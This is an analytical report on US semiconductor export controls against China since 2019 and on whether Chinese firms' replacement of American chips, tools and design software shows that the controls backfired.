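# Chinese firms' "de-Americanization" of supply chains as evidence that US export controls backfire

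## The US restrictions and the meaning of "de-Americanization" and "backfire"

Since May 2019 the United States has restricted sales of its chips, chipmaking machines and design software to Chinese companies. The restrictions began with Huawei, which makes phones and telecoms equipment, and by October 2022 they included rules for all of China. Over the same period Chinese firms worked to remove American goods from their products and factories, which the industry calls "de-Americanization". Critics in the United States see this as proof that the controls have backfired. Supporters reply that Chinese firms have replaced less than they claim, that Beijing wanted the replacement long before 2019, or that it matters little as long as China stays behind in AI.

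### How a chip comes about

Engineers design a chip with electronic design automation (EDA) software, which lays out the circuits and checks them before manufacture. A factory, called a fab (or a foundry if it makes chips to other firms' designs), then builds the circuits on a silicon wafer. Its chipmaking tools repeatedly coat the wafer, pattern it with light, etch it, clean it and inspect it. An AI processor also needs stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it, and memory chips usually come from separate manufacturers. Other plants then cut the wafer into chips, package them and test them.

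American firms were strong at most of these steps around 2019. According to Nikkei Asia's *US-China tech war*, US companies held about 90 percent of the market for design software and more than 80 percent for some kinds of chipmaking tools, including those for etching and wafer inspection. These figures date from about spring 2021, so they only approximate the 2019 shares. The main American gap was in lithography, the patterning step, where the Dutch firm ASML was the only maker of the most advanced machines. The leading foundry, TSMC, was Taiwanese, and Samsung of South Korea led in memory. Both relied heavily on American tools, so Washington could block sales of chips even when no American company had made them.

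Huawei also bought a great deal directly from the United States. American companies accounted for a third of its expenses by 2019 and for 33 of its 92 top suppliers, according to *Backfire*. The report is by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that opposes the way the US government went after Huawei.

### The restrictions, 2019 to 2026

On 16 May 2019 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, put Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates on the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations that may receive specified goods only under licence. Suppliers needed a licence to send Huawei any item subject to US export rules, and the bureau would presume denial of any application. The bureau's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) cites an indictment that accused Huawei of breaking US sanctions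 on Iran as the ground for the listing. The listing cut Huawei off from American goods and from foreign goods with more than a set share of controlled American content, except where temporary or individual licences allowed them. Huawei could still buy a chip made in Taiwan with little American content, even if American machines had made it.

A year later the bureau targeted those chips with the foreign direct product rule, an existing rule that extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) gives two examples of how the May 2020 version applies. If a listed Huawei company designs a circuit with controlled EDA software, the design is subject to US rules. If a foreign foundry then makes the chip on American equipment that is essential to its production, the chip is also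 subject to them, and the foundry needs a licence to send it to Huawei. Foundries had 120 days to ship chips already in production.

As JD Supra explained, the May rule covered only products that Huawei itself had produced or developed. Huawei could therefore still buy another company's chip from the same foundry. In August 2020 the bureau extended the rule to any foreign-made item based on US software or technology that would go into a part Huawei made, bought or ordered, and to any transaction involving such items in which a listed Huawei company took part. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* gave the aim as treating foreign chips made with US technology "to the same degree as comparable U.S. chips". The temporary general licence that had softened the 2019 listing expired at the same time.

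The U.S. Department of Commerce added SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, to the Entity List in December 2020 on milder terms. SMIC's American suppliers needed licences, but the department refused them by default only for items uniquely required to make chips at 10 nanometres and below. (These figures label manufacturing generations, with smaller numbers for newer, denser chips.) SMIC mostly made older types at the time. A Commerce official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC* (2020) called the measure "a forward-looking technology redline".

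The rules of 7 October 2022 applied to China as a whole. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists licence requirements for high-performance computing chips, for goods bound for Chinese supercomputers, and for goods bound for any fab in China that makes:

- logic chips with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below
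- DRAM, the working memory of computers, at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less
- NAND flash, the memory that stores data, with 128 layers or more.

Licence applications to supply Chinese-owned fabs above these thresholds faced a presumption of denial, while those for foreign-owned fabs in China were reviewed case by case. The rules also barred Americans from helping such fabs without a licence, wherever the equipment came from. They covered items for developing or producing chipmaking tools as well, so a Chinese toolmaker hoping to replace an American machine could no longer count on American parts to build it.

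Some American companies redesigned their products to stay within the new limits. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed its test for chips to consider only computing power. The change was meant to cover a wider range of chips, as NAM's *Commerce Updates Chip-Export Restrictions* noted. From 17 November 2023 exporters also needed a licence to send advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. BIS confirmed this requirement in May 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). In December 2024 BIS added controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), 24 types of chipmaking tool and three types of software, and added 140 entries to the Entity List, including Chinese toolmakers.

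The US has since both tightened and loosened its restrictions. A September 2025 rule extended Entity List restrictions to majority-owned affiliates of listed firms, but within weeks the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it until 9 November 2026. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed case-by-case licensing of sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip.

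The newest restriction concerns chips that Chinese companies rent. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced American chip for its own data centre in Malaysia, for example, could still rent time on the same chip in another company's data centre. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence when it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a "significant volume" of computing power to companies headquartered in China, in another country under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. The bureau's stated purpose is to keep these companies from training advanced AI models on American chips. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence to continue. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems,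 such as those of online shops. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion, with an exception for US-headquartered companies. Chip designers in restricted countries also have fewer ways to get advanced chips made at foreign foundries under the rule.

### What counts as de-Americanization

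Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a maker of NAND flash memory founded in Wuhan in 2016, ran the best-described early programme. Nikkei Asia reported that by 2021 more than 800 people, including staff of YMTC's local suppliers, had worked on it full time for two years. They traced the origin of everything used to make the chips, from chemicals and production machines down to the screws in the machines, then did the same for YMTC's suppliers and those suppliers' own suppliers. Each supplier got a score for geopolitical risk. American parts scored worst, followed by Japanese, European and Chinese ones. YMTC's engineers visited local toolmakers to check their claims about where their parts came from, and managers raised the targets for Chinese-built machines almost every month. The account relies largely on unnamed people close to the project, and YMTC declined to be interviewed.

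The scoring shows that the company preferred Chinese suppliers but would accept any that were not American. De-Americanization therefore means a firm deliberately removing US-origin inputs from its products and production lines, whoever supplies the replacements. YMTC was not under sanctions when it began the programme. The US added it to the Entity List only in December 2022, as Silicon UK's *Blacklisted China Chip Giant YMTC Cuts 'Hundreds' Of Staff* reported, so the programme was a precaution in its first years.

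Much of the reporting measures localization, the replacement of foreign inputs with Chinese-made ones, rather than de-Americanization. Localization is a form of de-Americanization only when the replaced input is American. Replacing a Japanese machine with a Chinese one does not change a firm's dependence on the United States. In 2026 YMTC's third Wuhan fab passed 50 percent domestic tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50 percent domestic tooling threshold*, but that figure does not show how much of the remainder is American. Two years earlier, TechNode's *YMTC advances homegrown chipmaking technology* (2024) reported that YMTC still relied on key tools from ASML and Lam Research. Relying on either supplier counts against localization. Relying on Lam also counts against de-Americanization because Lam is a Californian company, and relying on ASML may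 also count because its Dutch machines contain American parts.

Conversely, a firm can de-Americanize without localizing if it replaces an American input with one from another foreign supplier, such as a Japanese company. This third-country substitution does not help China's own toolmakers.

Stockpiling is easy to confuse with both because the same firms do it at the same time. YMTC and SMIC filled a jointly owned warehouse with parts they thought they might lose. A stockpile gives a firm more time but does not end its dependence. A firm also has not de-Americanized if it still uses American goods that it already owns or has obtained irregularly. YMTC kept building production lines with American equipment while its engineers worked on a "Plan B" line free of US control. An analyst at Bernstein told Nikkei Asia that the company would certainly keep buying from American suppliers if it could.

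In its first year on the Entity List, Huawei worked to reduce its supply chain's reliance on US content, as Mayer Brown's *Huawei's Supply Chain Faces New Challenges with US Government's Proposed Rule* (2020) observed. Its design arm, HiSilicon, supplied chips to replace American ones, so Huawei's products contained fewer American components. But HiSilicon designed those chips with American software, and foreign foundries made them on American machines. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List*, the commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, said this "indigenization effort" was "still dependent on U.S. technologies". The department used that dependence in its May 2020 rule. TSMC had to stop supplying Huawei, and China's share of TSMC's revenue fell from 22 percent in the first quarter of 2020 to 6 percent a year later.

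Chinese firms de-Americanize to get out of Washington's reach, so the definition has to include the production lines that make a firm's parts, whoever owns them, and the design software. A useful test is whether the United States could still stop the product by refusing a licence. In May 2020 it could still stop Huawei's products this way, although Huawei might have counted as de-Americanized on a literal reading, since it had removed American parts from its products and the production lines in question belonged to TSMC.

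If this check were applied strictly, almost no advanced chip would count as de-Americanized. De-Americanization is better treated as a matter of degree, specifying which layer it has reached: the chips in the product, the software used to design them, the tools used to make them, or the parts inside those tools. In its own audit, YMTC found that high-end lenses, vacuum chambers and programmable chips in its suppliers' machines still came from the United States, Japan and Europe.

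### What counts as backfiring

A policy backfires when the outcome is worse, judged by the policy's own aim, than it would have been with no policy. People often claim that a policy has backfired when their evidence supports only a weaker claim.

In an invented example, the controls aim to limit the number of AI chips that Chinese firms can get, and without controls those firms would have had 100 in a given year. If they get 60, the controls have worked. If they still get 100, the controls have failed. If they get 60 for three years and 100 from then on, the controls worked for three years before their effect wore off. If they get 60 but American chipmakers lose a large customer, the controls have worked at a cost. The controls have backfired only if Chinese firms end up with more than 100. If the firms get 60 at first and 120 later, the verdict depends on which years matter most. The figure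 of 100 is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the controls. Nobody can observe it, and comparing chip numbers before and after the controls can't replace it.

ITIF states flatly that the controls on Huawei backfired. It cites, among other evidence, Huawei's share of the world market for telecoms equipment, which rose from 29 percent in early 2018 to 31 percent by 2024. That rise may show that the controls failed, but showing that they backfired would require an estimate of what the share would have been without them. ITIF also estimates that American companies lost more than $33 billion in sales between 2021 and 2024. That is a cost of the controls. It could lead to a backfire if, for instance, American firms had so much less to spend on research that their technical lead shrank, but showing this would take separate evidence.

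"The policy's own aim" also changed over time. The US government listed the company in 2019 over alleged sanctions violations, and ITIF argues that officials went further and tried to cripple it. The 2022 rules targeted China's ability to obtain and make advanced chips, which the government tied to weapons, surveillance and AI. According to Arnold & Porter (2022), the bureau cited the national security adviser's goal to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" at a briefing on those rules. Because a lead is relative, the American lead can grow even while Chinese chipmakers improve every year.

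The United States can achieve one of these aims without the other. Huawei's share of world smartphone shipments fell from 20 percent in 2019 to almost nothing before partly recovering. That fall is a success if the aim was to punish Huawei, but it has little to do with how many AI chips other Chinese firms could get. Huawei could also win back all its business while Chinese AI developers remained short of computing power.

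News of a Chinese chip or tool taking an American one's place supports at most the first premise of the critics' argument. In full, and with the terms defined as above, the argument runs:

1. Chinese firms have replaced American inputs in their products and production lines.
2. The US export controls caused them to do so.
3. Because of this replacement the United States is worse off, by the controls' own aim, than it would have been without the controls.

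Therefore the controls have backfired.

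## How far Chinese firms have replaced American inputs

Chinese firms have gone furthest in replacing the American parts inside Huawei phones. They have replaced much less of the American software and machinery needed to make the phones' processors. Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. Independent specialists can check some of it through teardowns, taking a product apart and examining its chips. Teardowns usually show who made a chip and how, but not which machines or software the maker used.

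### Components and circuit boards

Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, said in February 2023 that over three years the company had replaced more than 13,000 parts with Chinese ones and redesigned more than 4,000 circuit boards. Teardowns can't confirm these totals, because each covers a single product and can't show which parts were removed. The figures also don't specify how many of the replaced parts were American. Huawei's suppliers could still sell it a good deal in those years. *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, cites a Reuters count that Washington approved licences worth $61 billion for these suppliers between November 2020 and April 2021.

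Chinese substitutes exist for most ordinary phone parts. Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* reported that by late 2024 Chinese suppliers had competitive displays, batteries, camera lenses, circuit boards and certain chips. In China, they had also largely displaced American and Japanese makers of radio frequency chips, which connect a phone to the network. Some sold Bluetooth and Wi-Fi chips for as little as 1 yuan (14 US cents).

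Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, claimed that Huawei could source every component and chip for its Mate 70 phones in China. In September 2026 Huawei claimed that its newest phone chip contained no US-made components. It had already declared its phones free of US components in 2019 (Amir, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components*, 2026). TSMC was still making Huawei's processors on American machines then, so such claims don't necessarily show independence from US technology.

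### HarmonyOS

The 2019 listing also cut off Huawei's new phones from Google's apps and services. Huawei responded with its own operating system, HarmonyOS. Early phone versions still ran Android apps, but HarmonyOS 7, on the Mate 90 phones of October 2026, runs without Android. Huawei says the system supports more than 450,000 apps and services, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026). That total doesn't show how many are full apps or how well they work.

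Chinese buyers seem to accept HarmonyOS. Huawei's phone shipments in China rose 13 percent in the first eight months of 2026 while the overall market shrank 7 percent, according to the research firm IDC. Lower prices may have helped, since the average Huawei phone sold for 14.7 percent less in the second quarter than a year earlier. Huawei's comeback has mostly been in China, so its sales are weaker evidence of whether HarmonyOS could replace Android abroad.

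### Phone processors

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023 with a processor that US controls were meant to prevent it from obtaining. HiSilicon designed the chip, and CSIS judged the design at least equal to Western phone chips of the 7-nanometre generation. The chip also combined the processor and 5G modem on one piece of silicon, which Apple did not expect to do for another three years.

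SMIC made the chip on its 7-nanometre-class N+2 process. Huawei had moved production from Taiwan to China, but SMIC's factory also depended on American technology, as did every other 7-nanometre fab in the world. Industry experts told CSIS that all of China's toolmakers together could supply less than 10 percent of the types of advanced equipment such a fab needs. SMIC patterned the chip with deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML. It could not buy ASML's newer extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print finer lines in fewer steps. TSMC had mass-produced 7-nanometre chips without EUV by 2018, so the method was already known.

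The design software was probably American as well. Huawei announced only in March 2023 that it had software for designing 14-nanometre chips, and nobody outside the company had verified the claim. CSIS reasoned that Huawei could not have finished 7-nanometre software in time to design a chip for a phone on sale that August. Industry officials thought HiSilicon had most likely used pirated American programs.

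The memory in Huawei's phone came from SK Hynix, a South Korean company. SK Hynix said it had stopped dealing with Huawei after the US sanctions, and it began investigating how Huawei had obtained the chips. The Korean memory means that the phone's components were not all Chinese, but it is compatible with Huawei replacing American components.

SMIC improved slowly after that. The teardown firm TechInsights found the same N+2 process in a laptop that Huawei launched in May 2025, which had been rumoured to contain a 5-nanometre chip (*Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology*, 2025). The next process, N+3, turned up that December in the Mate 80 Pro Max. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes it as a scaled-down version of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology that comes close to 5 nanometres.

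A second teardown laboratory, at the research firm SemiAnalysis, reached a similar result. It found that SMIC's N+3 process packs transistors about as densely as N6, TSMC's refined 7-nanometre process (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, 2026). SMIC reaches this density by patterning the same layer repeatedly with DUV machines. N+3's finest wires sit closer together than those in Intel's latest laptop chips, but the laboratory calls that comparison cherry-picked. Huawei's Kirin 9030 chip also uses power less efficiently than foreign rivals (Lee, *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, 2026). Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker that can still buy from TSMC, has its processors made at 3 nanometres.

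Huawei tried to make the Mate 90 series faster through chip design. The Kirin 9050 Pro uses a technique Huawei calls LogicFolding, which arranges the chip's wiring in three dimensions. An independent teardown found a stacked chip (Bùi, *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*). Huawei says its top models run 31 percent faster than the previous generation. But the method uses more wafers per chip, and Yu admitted that advanced capacity in China "remains very limited". Only the more expensive phones have the new chip, while the standard Mate 90 has a Kirin 9030 (Chu, 2026, *Chinese tech giant Huawei unveils Mate 90 series smartphones*).

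Huawei did not disclose who makes the Kirin 9050 Pro, though most observers assume it is SMIC. Yu said that China's advanced chipmaking still relies on DUV machines. Even if the chip contains no US-made components, as claimed, making it therefore still requires foreign tools, which were also the Mate 60 Pro's main dependence.

### AI chips and their memory

Huawei's Ascend processors are the best-known Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. Each combines processor dies, which are pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). HiSilicon designs the dies and SMIC is their main manufacturer, but TSMC has also made Huawei designs that reached it through a third party, according to *Innovation under Pressure* (Triolo 2026). In October 2024 TSMC halted shipments to at least two customers that it suspected of helping Huawei evade the controls. A year later China's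 commerce ministry blacklisted TechInsights for reporting on the Taiwanese production.

SMIC struggles to make the Ascend dies because they are large, and a single flaw can ruin one. Triolo cites reports of fewer than ten good dies out of roughly sixty per wafer.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is even harder to replace. SK Hynix and Samsung hold about 85 percent of the world market and the American firm Micron has the rest, according to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report from the research firm Rhodium Group (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues 2026). Since the US controls of December 2024 cut off HBM sales to China, Huawei has been drawing on its stockpile of Korean HBM2E, an older generation.

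China's best hope of replacing foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is CXMT, a memory maker that already competes in ordinary DRAM. Its DRAM is two to three years behind the leaders', but its share of world capacity has risen from 10 percent to more than 16 percent since 2024. HBM is harder to make because the maker has to stack several DRAM chips and connect them vertically, and one bad layer can spoil the stack. In February 2026 Triolo expected CXMT to produce mainly HBM2 and HBM2E that year, with a limited start on HBM3. CXMT aimed to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 and to open an HBM3 packaging plant in Shanghai by the end of the year. In August Goujon and colleagues still called its ability to mass-produce HBM3 unproven.

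Market shares are hard to interpret because an Ascend chip counts as Chinese even if its memory is Korean. The consultancy TrendForce projected that Chinese suppliers would take half of China's AI chip market in 2026, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Nvidia alone held about 70 percent in 2024, by one broker's estimate. Customers who switch from Nvidia also have to give up CUDA, its software that most AI developers rely on. The AI developer Zhipu and the state-owned operator China Telecom claimed in January 2026 to have trained advanced models using only Huawei's hardware and software, but Triolo did not expect a general move away from Nvidia that year.

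### Design software

Chinese designers of advanced chips still use electronic design automation (EDA) software from Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens, according to Triolo. Cadence and Synopsys are American, and Siemens is a German company that bought an American EDA business. Chinese EDA firms have gained only a very small share of the market, mostly for designing older kinds of chip.

Reports of new Chinese chip design software can be misleading. In October 2025 Chinese media reported that SiCarrier, a toolmaker with close ties to Huawei, had new chip design software, but the program was for laying out circuit boards. SiCarrier has since added a chip design tool that makes finished chips easier to test. Industry observers told Triolo that HiSilicon had developed it.

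HiSilicon has been unable to renew its American software licences since 2020. Triolo writes that it nonetheless appears to have the source code of the most advanced programs, and gets upgrades and support through a secondary market. If so, the United States has lost much of its control over this software even though Huawei has not replaced it, because HiSilicon can use it without a licence.

### Chipmaking tools

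Estimates of Chinese firms' share of China's chipmaking-tool market differ widely. CSIS gives 10 to 15 percent before the controls, 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025. The last two figures come from the China Semiconductor Industry Association via Chinese-language media, according to TrendForce's *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026). But TrendForce's *China's Semiconductor Equipment Industry Booming, Self-Sufficiency to Reach 50% by 2025?* (2025) put the 2024 share at 13.6 percent, citing the news site TechNews without naming an original source or method.

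The 13.6 and 25 percent figures are both for 2024, so growth cannot explain the gap between them. They probably measure different things, although neither article gives enough detail to be sure. One might be calculated by value and the other by number of machines, or only one might include packaging and testing equipment.

Whether a toolmaker counts as Chinese can depend on the definition used. Mattson Technology is based in the United States but has belonged to a Chinese state investor since 2016. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts it as Chinese, and Mattson's sales are the main reason China ties with Japan for first place in dry stripping tools, which remove leftover coating from wafers.

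Two other estimates for all tools put the Chinese share at about a quarter. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* (2026) reports that this share rose from 8 percent in 2021 to 23.2 percent in 2025. Goujon and colleagues estimated in August 2026 that foreign suppliers held roughly three quarters of the market. A quarter is a safer figure than 35 percent, and still means the Chinese share has roughly tripled since 2021.

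The 30 percent target in Made in China 2025, the government's industrial plan, applied to equipment for 20- to 14-nanometre processes, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. The industry association's figure is often said to beat that target, but it includes tools for much older chips, so it cannot show whether China met the target.

Chinese toolmakers have done best in etching and deposition, the coating step. TrendForce reports that they supply more than 40 percent of China's market for both. Naura, which makes almost every type of tool except lithography machines, supplies over 60 percent of the oxidation and diffusion furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines. In late 2025 it overtook Tokyo Electron and the American firm KLA to become the third-largest supplier in China outside lithography. AMEC, the leading Chinese maker of etching tools, says more than 8,800 of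 its process chambers were in use by June 2026 (China Daily, *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment*, 2026).

Triolo reports that Naura and AMEC have replaced American suppliers at SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, whose own programme had begun in 2019. This is de-Americanization as well as localization. Some Chinese toolmakers also claimed in December 2024 that they had already replaced the American components in their machines.

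Worldwide, the American position has changed less. Chinese firms' share of the deposition equipment market rose from 2 to 7 percent between 2019 and 2024, but CSET found that Japan lost about as much as China gained, while the American share held at around 61 percent. In atomic layer deposition, which the most advanced chips need, Chinese firms had less than 1 percent. Equipment for older chips is easier to replace. For equipment that can make chips at 7 nanometres or below, IDC put China's self-sufficiency at under 10 percent, according to *China's Chipmaking Still Crippled by US Block of Dutch Lithography*.

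Huawei's affiliate SiCarrier is trying to fill that gap. It works only on tools for 7 nanometres and below, and claims to have machines in most of China's advanced fabs, either in production or on trial. An executive at a large equipment maker disputed this, saying that as far as he knew, neither SMIC nor Hua Hong, another big foundry, used them in production.

Lithography is the weakest point. TrendForce reports a domestic share of 18 percent, but Tom's Hardware cites Nikkei figures of only 1 percent. The higher number may include simpler machines, such as those for packaging, of which the Chinese firm AMIES had delivered 500 by August 2025. Public procurement data also suggest that lithography lags. State-backed buyers placed 421 orders for Chinese lithography tools and components in 2025, worth about 850 million yuan in total. The average order was about 2 million yuan (roughly $280,000),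 a tiny fraction of the price of an advanced ASML machine.

SMIC is testing a Chinese-made immersion DUV machine, the type it buys from ASML to make its advanced chips. The machine comes from Yuliangsheng, which is part-owned by SiCarrier, and is probably meant for 28-nanometre production at first. A Huawei-led team has also built an EUV prototype. Reuters reported in December 2025 that the prototype could generate EUV light but had not produced working chips, and that usable production was unlikely before 2030. Triolo thinks usable production could come sooner, but industry observers had seen no independent proof that the prototype could even generate EUV light.

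These are shares of sales, and a fab keeps its machines for many years. Even if SMIC and CXMT bought only Chinese tools from now on, they would still depend on foreign firms to service the machines they already have. In August 2026 the US Congress was considering the MATCH Act, a bill to make allied countries restrict that servicing and the supply of spare parts.

### The 70 percent goal

The best-known target for this work is 70 percent self-sufficiency by 2028. Many reports attribute it to Ren, but its origin is doubtful. Triolo traces it to an unofficial summary that circulated online after Ren and other business leaders met President Xi Jinping in February 2025. The official *People's Daily* later published only a narrower remark by Ren, that worry about a shortage of chips and operating systems had eased.

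It is also unclear whether the 70 percent refers to chips or tools. Chinese companies supplied 33 percent of the domestic chip market in 2024, according to Nikkei figures cited by TrendForce (2026). Made in China 2025 had set the same 70 percent goal for chips by 2025, and China missed it by a wide margin. For tools, Yole Group projects only 39 percent by 2030.

Triolo, who considers the US controls a failure, calls the goal of de-Americanization "certainly attainable in some but not all areas". The evidence on tools fits this view, since the goal is plausible for etching but not for lithography. He thinks complete freedom from American technology is still "quite distant".

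In late 2024, before the goal became public, Martijn Rasser, managing director of the research firm Datenna, told Nikkei Asia that Huawei could get small quantities of good chips, but at yields too low to be economical. Triolo's figures for Ascend dies suggest that this was still true in early 2026. But low yields are a problem of cost, and a government willing to pay for the waste could still raise the Chinese share.

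The table shows how far replacement had gone by late 2026.

| Layer | Status | Chinese replacement | Main foreign input that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary phone components and circuit boards | Largely replaced | Many domestic suppliers | Some parts, such as the Korean memory in the Mate 60 Pro |
| Phone operating system | Replaced in China | HarmonyOS | No Android, according to Huawei |
| Phone processors | Partly replaced | HiSilicon design, SMIC manufacture | American and Dutch tools, probably American design software |
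| AI processors | Partly replaced | Ascend and other Chinese designs | The same tools and software, and some production in Taiwan |
| HBM | Still dependent | Early generations from CXMT, with HBM3 unproven | Stockpiled Korean memory |
| EDA software | Still dependent | Some tools for older chips | Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens |
| Etching and deposition tools | Partly replaced | Naura, AMEC and Piotech | American and Japanese tools, above all for advanced chips |
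| Lithography tools | Still dependent | Simpler machines, with an immersion DUV machine on trial | ASML machines and their servicing |

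## Whether the controls caused the replacement

Chinese firms have replaced a good deal of American technology since 2019, but the timing alone doesn't show that the controls caused this. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the controls, so both sides infer it from how Chinese firms behaved before 2019 and how firms that the United States didn't restrict behaved afterwards. On this evidence, Beijing decided to replace American technology long before the controls, which made firms do it faster.

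### Why fabs began to buy Chinese tools

The critics argue that Chinese fabs preferred proven foreign tools because a fab loses money whenever a tool ruins wafers or stands idle. In *Innovation under Pressure*, Triolo argues that without the controls, the fabs would have stayed reluctant to rely on inferior domestic tools. That reluctance made it hard for Chinese toolmakers to improve their machines, because they needed time on real production lines and few fabs would let them in until the machines were better.

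The controls gave Chinese fabs two new reasons to buy Chinese tools. Some fabs lost their American suppliers outright, as YMTC did in 2022 and CXMT did in January 2025. Others could still buy American tools but had to plan for being cut off, so buying a slightly worse Chinese machine became sensible insurance. Once the Chinese tools were in use, their makers could find and fix the faults. Triolo writes that AMEC and Naura gained production experience at YMTC, CXMT and SMIC faster than they otherwise would have, and that this moved them from copying foreign tools to improving their own.

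The critics' best evidence is how little Beijing had achieved before the controls. In *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell of CSIS write that the government had pressed companies to buy Chinese chips for decades, with disappointing results. It had also supported toolmakers heavily since 2014. Yet domestic tools had only 10 to 15 percent of the Chinese market before the controls, a low share that the three blame on weak demand from fabs. The article puts the share at 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025, though more cautious estimates for 2025 are closer to 25 percent. The new element was the risk of losing foreign supplies, since state money and political pressure already existed.

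This argument has a gap. The same CSIS article concedes that the gains probably came from tools for older chips, and fabs making older chips could mostly go on buying American machines. They may have switched as a precaution, as YMTC did from 2019, or because Beijing told them to. In late 2025 officials began unofficially asking for 50 percent of the tools in new fab capacity to be domestic. According to Triolo, they typically reject proposals below that level, though they are more lenient about tools for advanced chips. The industry ministry had reportedly told telecoms operators in 2024 to remove all foreign chips from their networks by 2027.

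An order like that is enough to explain a purchase. To attribute the replacement to the controls, critics have to show that without them, either Beijing would not have given the orders or companies would have resisted, as they had before. The second is plausible given the record, but nobody has measured how much of the increase came from fear of Washington rather than obedience to Beijing.

### Beijing's plans and Huawei's "spare tire"

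Supporters of the controls reply that China would have moved away from American suppliers anyway. In 2014 the government set up the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, to finance chip companies. A year later it announced Made in China 2025, with its goal of 70 percent self-sufficiency in chips. CSIS cites an estimate that public funding for the chip industry has reached $150 billion so far. But Chinese-made chips met only about 30 percent of domestic demand in 2025.

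The plans therefore show that Beijing wanted to replace foreign chips, but not that it could have done so as quickly without the controls. They also changed in response to American policy. The CSIS study of the Mate 60 Pro describes the 2018 controls on ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, and Huawei's listing a year later as a turning point. Self-sufficiency in chips went from being a priority of industrial policy to one of national security, and Xi Jinping gave it regular attention. Later spending, such as the $47 billion third phase of the Big Fund, might therefore not have happened without the controls.

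ITIF traces Huawei's own plans to October 2012, when a US House committee published a report on the company's practices and its ties to the Chinese military. Huawei more than tripled its research spending between 2013 and 2020, although ITIF says global expansion may have been part of the reason. In 2015 it launched LiteOS, a small operating system whose functions later went into HarmonyOS. That year it also joined SMIC, Qualcomm and the Belgian research centre Imec in a venture to develop 14-nanometre production. Its stocks of raw materials, which include electronic components, grew by more than 86 percent from 2017 to 2018. The day after the US announced the controls, HiSilicon's chief executive wrote that the company had been preparing a "spare tire".

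This fits poorly with ITIF's own conclusion that the controls backfired. If Huawei had spent more than six years building substitutes, the controls made it use an ability to do without American suppliers that it already had. Until 2019 Huawei spent a third of its budget on American suppliers, and two months before the listing a spokesperson said its backup systems were only for "extenuating circumstances". HarmonyOS came out three months after the listing. Without the controls, Huawei might have kept buying from American suppliers and held its substitutes in reserve.

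SMIC's 7-nanometre process, N+2, is weaker evidence for the critics. CSIS found that SMIC was working on it by early 2020, before Washington cut Huawei off from TSMC and more than two years before the October 2022 rules. SMIC would probably have developed it anyway, but the controls gave it Huawei as a customer, since Huawei could no longer have its processors made in Taiwan.

### Comparing listed and unlisted firms

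Economists have compared Chinese firms on US restriction lists with similar unlisted firms. Both groups operated under Made in China 2025, so that plan alone can't easily explain why they diverged.

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, uses a database of supplier relationships to track Chinese firms on the Entity List and two similar lists. After listing, these firms ended more relationships with American suppliers than unlisted firms did, and formed more with Chinese ones. Their total number of suppliers hardly changed, so Chinese suppliers seem to have replaced the American ones. The listed firms' existing suppliers outside the United States also earned more revenue, especially those in countries allied with it, which suggests that the firms replaced some American goods with goods from third countries too.

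This is the most direct evidence for the second premise, but a count of relationships doesn't show how much a firm bought or how good the replacements were. The comparison could also understate the effect of the controls if unlisted firms replaced American suppliers as a precaution, because the controls would then have influenced both groups and the difference between them would shrink.

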